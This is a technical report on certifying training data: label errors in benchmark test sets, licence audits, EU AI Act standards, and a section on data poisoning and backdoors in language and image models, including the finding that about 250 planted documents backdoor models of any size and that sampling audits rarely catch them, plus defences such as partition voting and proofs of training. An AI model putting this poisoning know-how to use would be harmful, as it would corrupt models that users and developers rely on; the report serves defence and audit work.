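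Adding images that a car will almost never encounter can make the data more relevant. A developer can include images that an attacker has altered, with their correct labels, so that the model learns to resist such changes. The developer can also add a "dustbin" class for things that are not road signs, such as shop logos, which the classifier would otherwise have to label as signs.

Balance is the easiest property to measure because it concerns only the dataset itself, whereas completeness concerns how the dataset compares with the world outside. A set with 1,000 photographs of every sign is balanced by class, even if they were all taken at noon. Counting also reveals other imbalances, such as a set of volunteers who are nearly all between 20 and 40. It is harder to establish how much that imbalance affects the model's treatment of older people.

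A balanced test set can give a misleading failure rate, however. Imagine that common signs make up 95% of those a car passes and the classifier misreads 1% of them, while rare signs make up the other 5% and it misreads 20%. Its error rate on the road is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%.

A test set with equal numbers of common and rare signs would give an error rate of 10.5%, which overstates how often the car will misread a sign on real roads. The lower figure doesn't show how poorly the car reads rare signs. A certifier needs the error rate for each group and the proportion of each on real roads.

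Accuracy covers both measurements and labels. Some labels have no obvious right answer. Ashmore and colleagues ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist, and two careful labellers could easily disagree. Their survey found few methods for assuring accuracy, perhaps because researchers tend to reuse the same well-known datasets and so think less about how to collect and label data.

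### What "complete" refers to

Measuring completeness requires a reference set of inputs. Ashmore and colleagues use four: the operational domain and the failure domain, both from the road-sign certificate; the adversarial domain, which contains inputs from an attacker; and the input domain, which contains everything the software can accept.

The input domain is far too large for a dataset to cover. The number of possible grey-scale images of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has 157,827 digits, although nearly all of these images look like static. An assessor can still plot how the samples spread across a few measurable features and look for large empty regions. If the dataset contains no photographs taken in dim light at more than 40 metres, the classifier's output for such photographs is a guess. Ashmore and colleagues suggest that the system should detect when an input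 comes from the middle of such a gap.

For the failure domain, engineers can go through the system's design and list the faults that would change the image. They can leave out some faults, such as those the camera's self-test would catch before any image reached the model. Collecting real examples of the rest may be expensive or dangerous, so developers usually have to create artificial ones and then show that they look like real faults.

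A team can examine the adversarial domain by trying known attacks and feeding the model malformed inputs. These tests provide little evidence about attacks nobody has thought of.

The operational domain matters most for ordinary driving, and it is hard to describe in terms of pixels. Engineers usually describe it by conditions such as weather and light.

### A worked example of coverage

Suppose an engineer chooses six conditions for photographs of road signs and divides each into four values.

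| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snow |
| Light | Daylight, low sun, dusk, night |
| State of the sign | Clean, dirty, faded, partly hidden |
| Distance | Under 10 m, 10–25 m, 25–50 m, over 50 m |
| Viewing angle | Straight on, from the left, from the right, from below |
| Road | Motorway, main road, country lane, town street |

Six conditions with four values each have 4⁶ = 4,096 possible combinations, but only 240 pairs of values, such as "fog" with "night". This is because the six conditions can pair up in 15 ways, and each pairing has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values. Every photograph covers 15 of these pairs, one for each pairing of conditions.

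Just 25 photographs can cover every pair. To see how, pretend that each condition has five values, numbered 0 to 4. For each choice of *a* and *b* from 0 to 4, take a photograph whose six values are

*a*, *b*, *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*, *a* + 3*b* and *a* + 4*b*,

subtracting 5 from any result as often as necessary to bring it below 5. Any two of the six values are enough to work out *a* and *b*, so every pair of values appears exactly once. Real conditions have only four values, so wherever a 4 comes up, put any real value in its place.

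The developer could then truthfully report 100% coverage of pairs even though the dataset lacks at least 4,071 of the 4,096 combinations. The dataset would include faded signs in fog, faded signs at night and signs on foggy nights, but it might not include a faded sign on a foggy night, and the classifier could fail in that case.

Covering all the combinations of the six conditions is much harder. If the combinations were equally common, a developer would need about 36,000 random photographs, on average, to see each one. On real roads, some are extremely rare. If each condition has one value that occurs 5% of the time, independently of the others, all six rare values will occur together in one photograph out of 64 million. The developer would have to stage or simulate that scene.

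A single photograph of each combination wouldn't establish much either. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 independent photographs without a mistake to support the claim that the failure rate is at most 1%. Each photograph counts towards 15 pairs of values, so supporting that claim for every pair would take at least 4,800 photographs. Supporting it for every combination would take about 1.2 million.

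The list of conditions should also include the type of sign. Ashmore and colleagues warn about animal pictures in which the background correlates with the type of animal. If every snowy photograph shows a 30 mph sign, a network may likewise learn to predict 30 mph from snow. Adding 100 types of sign as a seventh condition creates another 2,400 pairs to cover, and the check would then show that "snow" with "50 mph" is missing. No coverage figure can reveal a condition that the engineer left off the list, such as a sticker on the sign.

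### Wrong labels in standard test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten well-known test sets, whose labels researchers had long treated as correct.

Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a method called confident learning to choose the suspicious ones. A model first predicts the label of each example without having trained on that example. Comparing the predictions with the given labels yields an estimate of how often people confuse each class with each other class, and so of the total number of errors. The method then flags that number of examples, starting with those where

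(probability of the given label) − (highest probability of any other label)

is lowest. A sign with the label "30 mph" would score −0.85 if the model assigned 5% to "30 mph" and 90% to "80 mph", and would come near the top of the list.

Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, then looked at each flagged example and chose the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted the given label as an error if fewer than three of the five chose it. For the two largest datasets, the workers checked only a random sample of the flagged examples.

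| Dataset | Contents | Examples | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small images, 10 classes | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small images, 100 classes | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs of objects | 29,780 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
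| QuickDraw | Sketches | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 1,870 of 2,500 checked | 10.12% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 7,532 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 10.0 million | 533,249 | 732 of 1,000 checked | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 20,371 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

These rates are too low because they exclude errors in labels the method didn't flag. To check for such errors, experts examined 1,934 ImageNet photographs, including 1,000 that the method had not flagged. They spent an average of 67 seconds on each, compared with 5 seconds for the crowd workers. The experts rejected 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since the method had left 89% of ImageNet unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the true error rate is closer to 20% than to 6%.

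That 20% includes many photographs that show two things. If a picture contains both a desk and a lamp, "desk" isn't really a mistake, but a classifier that answers "lamp" is marked wrong. The experts found one clearly better label for only 3.2% of the unflagged photographs. Combined with their results for the flagged ones, this suggests that about 5% of ImageNet's labels are wrong in the ordinary sense.

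Correcting the label errors made little difference to the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But on the photographs for which there was a clearly better label, NASNet fell from first place under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes. However, part of the reversal may come from their use of ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, to find these photographs by flagging labels that differed from its predictions. ResNet-50 itself rose to second place.

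Wrong labels in a test set limit what a certifier can conclude from the test. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will score about 94%, and one that repeats the labellers' mistakes may score higher. A developer who wants to claim fewer than 3 errors in 1,000 needs a test set with well under 3 wrong labels in 1,000.

### Missing and wrong licences

A correctly labelled photograph can still come from someone who never agreed to its use. Licences are meant to settle whether data may be used. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) checked how well they do this by tracing 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections. Developers use these datasets for fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a language model to follow instructions.

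The annotators gathered every licence reported in the accompanying papers and on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where researchers share data or code. They then looked for a licence the creators had given specifically to the data, since a licence for the code may not cover the data. Finally, they sorted the datasets by permitted use, following the strictest licence where several applied.

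The three sites listed no licence for between 69% and 72% of the datasets. The annotators reduced this to 31%, so in many cases a licence existed but the site did not list it. Mahari and colleagues also report that the sites listed licences that were too permissive for between 16% and 29% of the datasets, often because a contributor had copied the licence for the code.

That last range can mislead because it includes restricted datasets for which a site listed no licence. A narrower count separates these out. The annotators found 432 datasets that their creators had limited to non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face listed more than a quarter of these (122) as open to commercial use, so a company that trusted the site's labels would have used them commercially, believing this was allowed. The site listed another 217 with no licence and only 93 with a restriction.

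The audit recorded the licences that dataset creators had declared, but some creators may not have had the right to grant them, since many had compiled text that other people wrote. The annotators also treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence. Those terms forbid using the output of OpenAI's models to build competing models, but it is disputed whether they bind someone who only downloads that output.

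In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) at Queen's University in Canada followed licences from datasets into models and applications, using records of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models. "Share-alike" licences require anything built from the data to carry the same terms, but only 3.9% of the links from share-alike datasets led to a model with that kind of licence.

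Even permissive licences have conditions. The common MIT licence, for example, requires anyone who passes the material on to include the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur et al., 2026) examined 1,015 datasets labelled as permissively licensed and found that 96.5% lacked the full licence text and only 2.3% had both the text and the notice. Most users of these datasets would therefore struggle to meet the conditions.

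*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most recent audit, traced 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one link had no declared licence. A popular dataset appears in many chains, so this figure is not the share of datasets that lack a declared licence. ImageNet alone, which has none, is linked to 1,709 applications. The audit covers only models whose developers list their training data, which is the case for just 7.1% of models on Hugging Face.

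A wrong licence label on a dataset can be expensive. The Books3 dataset contained 196,640 books from a pirate library, yet it circulated under an MIT licence. Anthropic and other companies trained models on it. When authors sued Anthropic, a US court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

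### What someone can certify about a dataset today

A certificate could cover a dataset's content, its origin or its documentation. Existing schemes and documents differ in which of these they cover, and none covers all three well.

ISO/IEC 5259 is an international series of standards on data quality for machine learning. Part 2 specifies measures of data quality and gives guidance on reporting them, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2024), a summary from the European standards bodies. Part 3 sets requirements for a quality management process but doesn't define detailed methods or metrics (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3*, 2024). Part 4 adds a framework for carrying out data-quality work, including how to organise labelling (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4*, 2024).

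An outside auditor could find that a developer's procedures meet Part 3 even if 6% of its labels are wrong, because the audit would assess the organisation rather than the labels. Measurements under Part 2 would be more direct evidence of the data's quality, though someone must still decide what values are good enough for a sign classifier.

**Datasheets for datasets**, which Gebru and colleagues first proposed in a 2018 preprint, are documents in which a dataset's creators describe why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what it is for, and how they will distribute and maintain it. The format gives a reviewer a good list of questions, but it doesn't require anyone else to check the creators' answers.

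Datasheets are also awkward for a model that learns from hundreds of datasets, because someone would have to read and reconcile hundreds of them. Mahari and colleagues built a tool that generates a shorter summary, listing each dataset's sources, licences and languages in a form that software can search. The summary works like a bibliography, and any errors in the underlying records carry over into it.

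Article 10 of the EU AI Act mainly concerns the content of datasets. It requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. ("Validation" here has its machine-learning sense.) These requirements resemble the four properties in the survey by Ashmore and colleagues. The article does not specify how representative the data must be; technical standards are supposed to supply that detail.

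Those standards are unfinished. One draft, prEN 18284, covers the quality and governance of datasets. *Artificial Intelligence*, a project summary from the German standards body DIN, lists metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. James Davenport, who leads the working group, outlined a June 2025 version in the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. That version had separate chapters for raw data and for annotations, and others for releasing, maintaining and retiring a dataset.

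A second draft, prEN 18283, covers bias. In July 2026, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported that both drafts were with the European Commission and would probably go out for public comment in September. The consultation on the bias draft opened in October (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*). By then the EU had formally recognised its first standard under the Act, but it covers quality management. The high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

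The standard on bias will have to settle questions that can't be answered by counting. Napolitano argues that its interpretation of fairness will in effect determine what compliance means. Checking whether a recruitment system makes more mistakes about one ethnic group also requires knowing people's ethnicity, which European privacy law protects. The 2026 amendments to the Act widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Davenport asks in slides how a standard could precisely define a legal condition such as "strictly necessary".

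**Fairly Trained**, a non-profit, certifies companies and products that offer generative AI, rather than datasets, based on the origin of their training data. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires that all training data be supplied by a rights holder under a contract for training, available under a suitable open licence, in the public domain worldwide, or owned by the developer. The same rule applies to any outside model that the developer builds on or uses to generate synthetic data. Applicants must also have a sound process for checking suppliers' rights and recording which data went into each model.

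The requirement to check suppliers is sensible because licence labels are often wrong. An applicant who relied on the MIT label on Books3 would not have met the requirement. But Fairly Trained checks the origin of data mainly by reviewing a written submission, though it may ask for more information. It re-evaluates the certificate each year. First-year fees run from $650 to $6,500, depending on revenue, which could pay for a document review but hardly for an inspection of millions of files. A document review may not reveal a dataset that the developer left out of its records.

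The certificate also does not cover data quality. A developer could license every photograph properly and still train a classifier for British signs on photographs of German ones.

### Corpora taken from the web

Measuring and certifying quality is harder for the huge collections of web text that developers use to train language models. Engineers can at least describe the operational domain of a sign classifier, but people may ask a general-purpose chatbot about anything, in any language, so there is no agreed reference for judging whether its training data is complete.

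A developer can choose a partial reference instead, such as the languages people speak. Mahari and colleagues did this for their fine-tuning datasets. For each country *k*, they calculated

*S*ₖ = Σ (share of people in *k* who speak a language) × (number of datasets that contain it),

adding up over all languages. English-speaking and Western European countries scored highest, and much of Asia, Africa and South America had little coverage. The score exposes large gaps, but it is generous, since a dataset with one sentence of Swahili counts as much as a dataset written entirely in Swahili. Even where a language did appear, the text usually came from North American or European creators and websites.

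"Accurate" also has a different meaning for data used to train language models. When a model learns to predict the next word of a web page, the right answer is whatever the page's author wrote. The data can therefore be a perfect record of the web and still contain false statements.

It is also difficult to keep test data separate from training data. A web corpus may well include the questions, and even the answers, from a test later used to evaluate the model. Searching for exact copies will miss translations and paraphrases. The June 2025 outline of the European data standard addresses this under "semantic independence", which would require test data to differ in meaning as well as in wording.

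Nobody can read a whole web corpus, so people inspect samples. Samples work well for common features. In QuickDraw, workers checked 2,500 of the 6.8 million flagged sketches, which was enough to estimate the error rate of the whole flagged set to within about two percentage points.

Random samples work badly for detecting rare problems. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 random documents from a corpus of a billion and find no private medical records. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that such records make up no more than 0.1% of the corpus, which could still be a million documents. To lower that limit to a thousand documents, they would have to read three million and still find none. That would take one person about 28 years of full-time work at 67 seconds per document, the pace of the ImageNet experts.

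A language model can read far more documents than people can, so a developer might use one to screen every document. In the ImageNet audit, however, more than two-thirds of the errors were among the labels that the screening method had passed, even though the labels it flagged were 2.6 times as likely to be wrong. Anyone who relies on automatic screening should therefore also have people check a random sample of the documents it approves.

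Random sampling offers little protection against someone who hides a few documents in a dataset. If an attacker planted 250 documents in a corpus of a billion documents, reviewers who read three million at random would have almost an even chance of missing all 250.

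## Tampered training data and proof of what a model was trained on

A dataset can meet every ordinary standard of quality and still contain a few examples that someone planted to change how a model behaves. Planting such examples is called data poisoning, and it can give the model a backdoor. For example, a sign classifier with a backdoor might read ordinary stop signs correctly but report a 50 mph limit whenever a stop sign has a particular sticker on it.

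Quality checks would probably miss this. Suppose an attacker planted 20 photographs among 40,000. Even if all 20 had wrong labels, they would add only 0.05 percentage points to the label error rate, which already averages at least 3.3% in well-known test sets. The classifier's accuracy would also look normal, because the test photographs wouldn't show the sticker.

### How few documents it takes

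Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of a language model's training text, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. The documents were meant to teach the model one narrow behaviour, which was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

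Models of every size acquired the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, while 100 were not enough. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Large corpora are harder to audit by sampling when an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed percentage. By the rule of three, an auditor has to read about 3*N*/*k* randomly chosen documents for a 95% chance of seeing one of *k* poisoned documents in a corpus of *N*. For *k* = 250 that is 1.2% of the corpus, or 12 million documents out of a billion, and the number grows in proportion to the corpus. If poisoning required a fixed percentage, the same sample size would do for any corpus. The auditor would also have to recognise a poisoned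 document on sight, which is easy for gibberish but may be hard for documents that teach subtler behaviour.

The experiment does not show that 250 documents would compromise a commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives later safety training, and in a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. More complicated behaviour might also take more examples to teach.

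### Inspecting the finished model

If a corpus is too large to search, an inspector might examine the trained model instead. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that this can't always work. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that decides on loans. The classifier does well in the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application, perhaps only in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

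One theorem covers inspectors who can query a model but not look inside it. It assumes, as modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do, then for any training procedure, a dishonest trainer can produce a model with a backdoor that no efficient inspector can find by querying. The backdoored and honest models give different answers to some inputs, but finding even one such input without the backdoor's key would be like forging a digital signature.

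Another theorem covers inspectors who can read all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that gives a network's first layer random weights and trains only the last layer. The dishonest trainer runs the right algorithm on the right data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, no efficient inspector can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

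These theorems rule out a fast test that catches every backdoor by querying the model. If inspectors can also read the weights, the theorems rule out a fast test that catches every backdoor only for the simple networks just described. Training adjusts all the layers of most modern networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a trainer could hide a backdoor as completely in one of those. An inspector can still catch a careless attacker, but if the trainer is untrustworthy, a clean report is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

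The theorems also limit what verification tools can prove about robustness. A sound tool will never prove that a backdoored model resists the small input changes that activate its backdoor. Where the theorems apply, fast tests can't distinguish backdoored models from honestly trained ones. A sound tool must therefore be slow or fail on most honestly trained models too, because a fast tool that succeeded on them would distinguish them from backdoored ones.

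A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Randomized smoothing does this if the change that activates the backdoor is small compared with the added noise, although a trainer who expects smoothing can prepare for it. Further training is less dependable against a dishonest trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can rewrite any network so that its answers stay the same but gradient descent, the standard training method, no longer changes it.

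An outsider who can only plant data has less power than a trainer who controls the whole process. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that reach a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. A defender who can see the weights can reconstruct the rule that triggers such a backdoor with no more labelled examples than the attacker used, because any training process that can teach the rule to the attacker's model can also teach it to the defender's. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, so the result is more useful for investigating a known backdoor than for discovering one.

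### Letting many models vote

Developers can also limit how much any small set of training examples can affect a prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into *k* separate parts, trains one model on each, and returns the label with the most votes. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so inserting or deleting an example changes only one part and at most one vote.

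If the winning label has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂, the answer can't change after any

⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*)/2⌋

insertions or deletions, where the brackets mean rounding down. The term *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 250 models vote, with 151 for "give way", 60 for "stop" and the rest for other labels. In the worst case, each change to the data moves one vote from "give way" to "stop". After 45 changes, "give way" still wins by 106 to 105, but a 46th change could reverse the result. Replacing an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so the guarantee covers up to 22 replacements.

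The guarantee is useful even after an attack. If the dataset contains 45 planted examples, removing them all would not change this answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the method also protects against backdoors, assuming the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. The vote can still be wrong if most of the models make the same mistake for reasons other than poisoning.

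The table gives results for three image datasets. The last column is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still have a correct, guaranteed answer.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 448 |
| | | 3,000 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 509 |
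| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 |
| | | 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 |
| German road signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 73.9% | 20 |
| | | 100 | 55.9% | 35.6% | 4 |

Using more models raises the limit on the number of changes that can be tolerated, which is at most *k*/2 for *k* models, but leaves each model with less data to learn from. With 100 models, each must learn 43 types of sign from only about 390 photographs, and the vote becomes nearly useless. Even the better road-sign result tolerates changes amounting to only 0.05% of the training set.

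The method does much better if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn general visual features from all the photographs and use only the labels in its own part. With 400 models, this version classified 95.8% of German signs correctly and tolerated 176 changed labels.

Voting is hard to apply to large language models. Withstanding 250 planted documents would take at least 500 models, even if all of them would otherwise agree. The 13-billion-parameter models in the poisoning experiment trained on up to 260 billion tokens, or word fragments. Splitting that many tokens among 500 models would give each 520 million, which would suit a model with only 26 million parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Every question would also have to go to all 500 models.

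*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned examples any method can tolerate is roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of clean examples needed for accurate prediction. If so, the number that partition voting tolerates is within a constant factor of the maximum, provided its models need as few examples as possible to learn.

A defender can get a stronger guarantee by looking inside the models, because the basic guarantee assumes that one bad example could completely control a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how much label changes can affect sufficiently wide networks. When the individual models are robust, splitting the training data into a few parts gives stronger guarantees than splitting it into very many. The paper covers only changed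 labels.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to the fine-tuning of language models. It distinguishes a guarantee that no word of an answer will change from a guarantee that the model won't produce a particular harmful answer. The second is often more useful, because a harmless rewording doesn't matter but a wrong account number in a bank transfer does. Ghitu and Wicker obtained guarantees of this second kind for an AI agent's use of software tools when an attacker could modify up to 0.5% of the dataset. In practical tests, voting also cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. Running all the models remains slow. The guarantee covers only the data divided among the models, so a backdoor in a pretrained model they all share could affect every vote.

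### Training transcripts and spot checks

Inspecting training data is useful only if the model was trained on that data, and a developer might train on one dataset and hand over a different, clean one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that developers give a verifier a training transcript containing the data, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. Repeating the whole training run would take far too much computation, so the verifier looks for signs of cheating and repeats only small parts of the run.

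Before training, the developer computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the whole dataset and uses the hash to generate the initial weights and the order of the examples. Changing a single bit of the data would produce a completely different order, which makes it very hard to find a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

The verifier then tests for memorisation. A model's loss is a measure of its prediction error, and for an example *d* and a checkpoint *W* the memorisation score is

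*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on held-out data) − (loss on *d*).

The score tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on *d*. If the transcript places an example in the fifth segment of training but the score doesn't jump there, that segment is suspicious. The verifier can retrain any such segment from its starting checkpoint and compare the resulting weights with the reported ones.

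Choi and colleagues simulated cheating on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and also examined models with up to 1 billion. Their checks exposed transcripts that joined two different runs or contained invented checkpoints. The memorisation test did not detect secretly added data, because the verifier can't test examples it has never seen, but retraining the affected segment revealed it. When run on 1% of the data, the hash and memorisation checks took 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting retraining.

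The method can miss small additions to the training data, which are all a backdoor requires. The 250 documents in the poisoning experiment totalled about 420,000 tokens, fewer than the 491,520 processed in each of the GPT-2 run's 18,000 training steps. Choi and colleagues state that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors, and they offer it as a set of useful checks without a proof of security. The verifier must also have suitable hardware and see the developer's confidential data and weights. The method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the training data aren't known in advance.

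### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The developer first publishes commitments to the dataset and the weights. A commitment hides the data but prevents the developer from changing it later. Software then expresses each training step as equations and produces a short proof that the committed values satisfy them. The verifier can check the proof in far less time than the training took.

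A proof of training is much stronger evidence than a spot check because a false claim has almost no chance of passing, but constructing the proof takes a great deal of computation. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model because it is long and often random, and each step depends on the one before.

Kaizen (*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, 2024) proves that a committed model was trained by gradient descent on a committed dataset. Its developers demonstrated it on a 10-million-parameter VGG-11 image classifier. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step. At that rate, proving a run with as many steps as the GPT-2 experiment would take about six months, even for a model one-twelfth the size of GPT-2.

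Fine-tuning is easier to prove than full training. *zkLoRA* (2025) proves each step of LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The paper applies the method to models such as LLaMA-2, which has billions of parameters. The proof covers the fine-tuning but not the much larger training run that produced the original model. *ZKPROV* (2025) reduces computation by linking a model to its claimed training data without proving every training step, so it doesn't show that the developer followed a stated procedure.

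In October 2026, Liang and colleagues still considered it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model. Their system instead proves what score a finished model gets on test text chosen by an auditor. The developer must commit to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the text, so the developer can't tailor the model to it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took under half a second. Although the system's name includes "proof of training", the proof does not involve the training data. It could show that a model scores well on a safety test, but not that the developer left pirated books out of the training data.

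Other systems do let auditors query the training data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which the developer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed dataset. Auditors can later request a calculation on the hidden data, such as a search for a particular book, and receive the result with a proof that it is correct.

Most of these proofs concern a rounded version of the model, because the cryptography works with whole numbers. Liang and colleagues, for instance, prove results about a copy of the model with integer weights, and the copy that customers use may behave slightly differently. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) takes a first step towards closing this gap with a protocol that lets both parties round their numbers. The protocol accepts a result that is close enough to the exact answer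 and, with high probability, rejects one that is too far from it. So far this is a theoretical result about general calculations, not a working system for training.

The other gap is that a dishonest trainer who manipulates only the random numbers could produce a valid proof of training for a backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, or that several independent servers generate them together. Deriving them from a hash of the dataset, as in the transcript method, should also leave a trainer much less room to cheat.

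### Audits in secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area where a program can run without interference from the machine's owner. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. If the program also records hashes of the data it read and the weights it produced, the attestation can link the data to the weights. The chip runs ordinary training code, so nobody has to construct a computationally demanding proof, and the main limit on model size is the amount of suitable hardware available. An auditor can test a finished model in the same way. The auditor's questions and the developer's weights come together only inside the protected area, so neither side has to reveal them to the other.

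The auditor has to trust the chip's design and manufacturer. Researchers have extracted secret keys from several such chips, and anyone with a key can forge attestations. An attestation covers only what happened inside the protected area, so if the program started from an existing model, the attestation doesn't show what data the developer used to train that model.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, argue that secure hardware alone can't settle disputes about which data a developer used. They recommend combining it with records of the data's origin and zero-knowledge proofs. They report that their own LoRA system takes 17 to 31 seconds to generate a proof for each training step, or roughly five to nine hours for a thousand steps. That would be practical for a bank or hospital that fine-tunes a model occasionally.

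### Proven data can still be bad data

Suppose a developer proves that a sign classifier was trained on a particular set of 40,000 photographs. The proof would be just as valid if the photographs showed German signs, if 6% of the labels were wrong, or if an attacker had planted 20 of the images, so someone still has to examine the photographs for such problems.

A proof of origin ensures that the examiner is looking at the right photographs, and it remains useful if the examiner misses something. If someone discovers a poisoned document years later, an auditor can check it against each developer's committed dataset to find out which models were trained on it. Without those commitments, the auditor would have to rely on whatever records the developers had kept.

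## Engineering standards and assurance cases

Suppose the developer of a road-sign classifier gives a certifier a dataset, a test score and a few mathematical guarantees. The certifier must still decide whether this is the right evidence and whether it justifies putting the classifier in a car. That depends partly on how the developer worked, including who reviewed the requirements, why the team chose one design over another, and whether the people who tested the model had also trained it. Engineering standards set out the work a developer should do and the records to keep, while an assurance case explains why others should find the results convincing.

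### A small assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When the argument is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. The nuclear, rail and defence industries used safety cases long before machine learning.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, evidence as something that establishes facts, such as a test report, and an argument as the reasoning that connects the two. Smaller claims support larger ones, and engineers often draw the structure as a diagram.

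*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car in the UK. The detector must find the stop sign in 95% of the video frames where one is on the car's path within 80 metres. The table gives a shortened argument that the detector is safe enough for this job.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
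|---|---|---|
| The requirement is strict enough | Braking calculations and a review by vehicle engineers | The engineers know the car's top speed and its worst braking performance |
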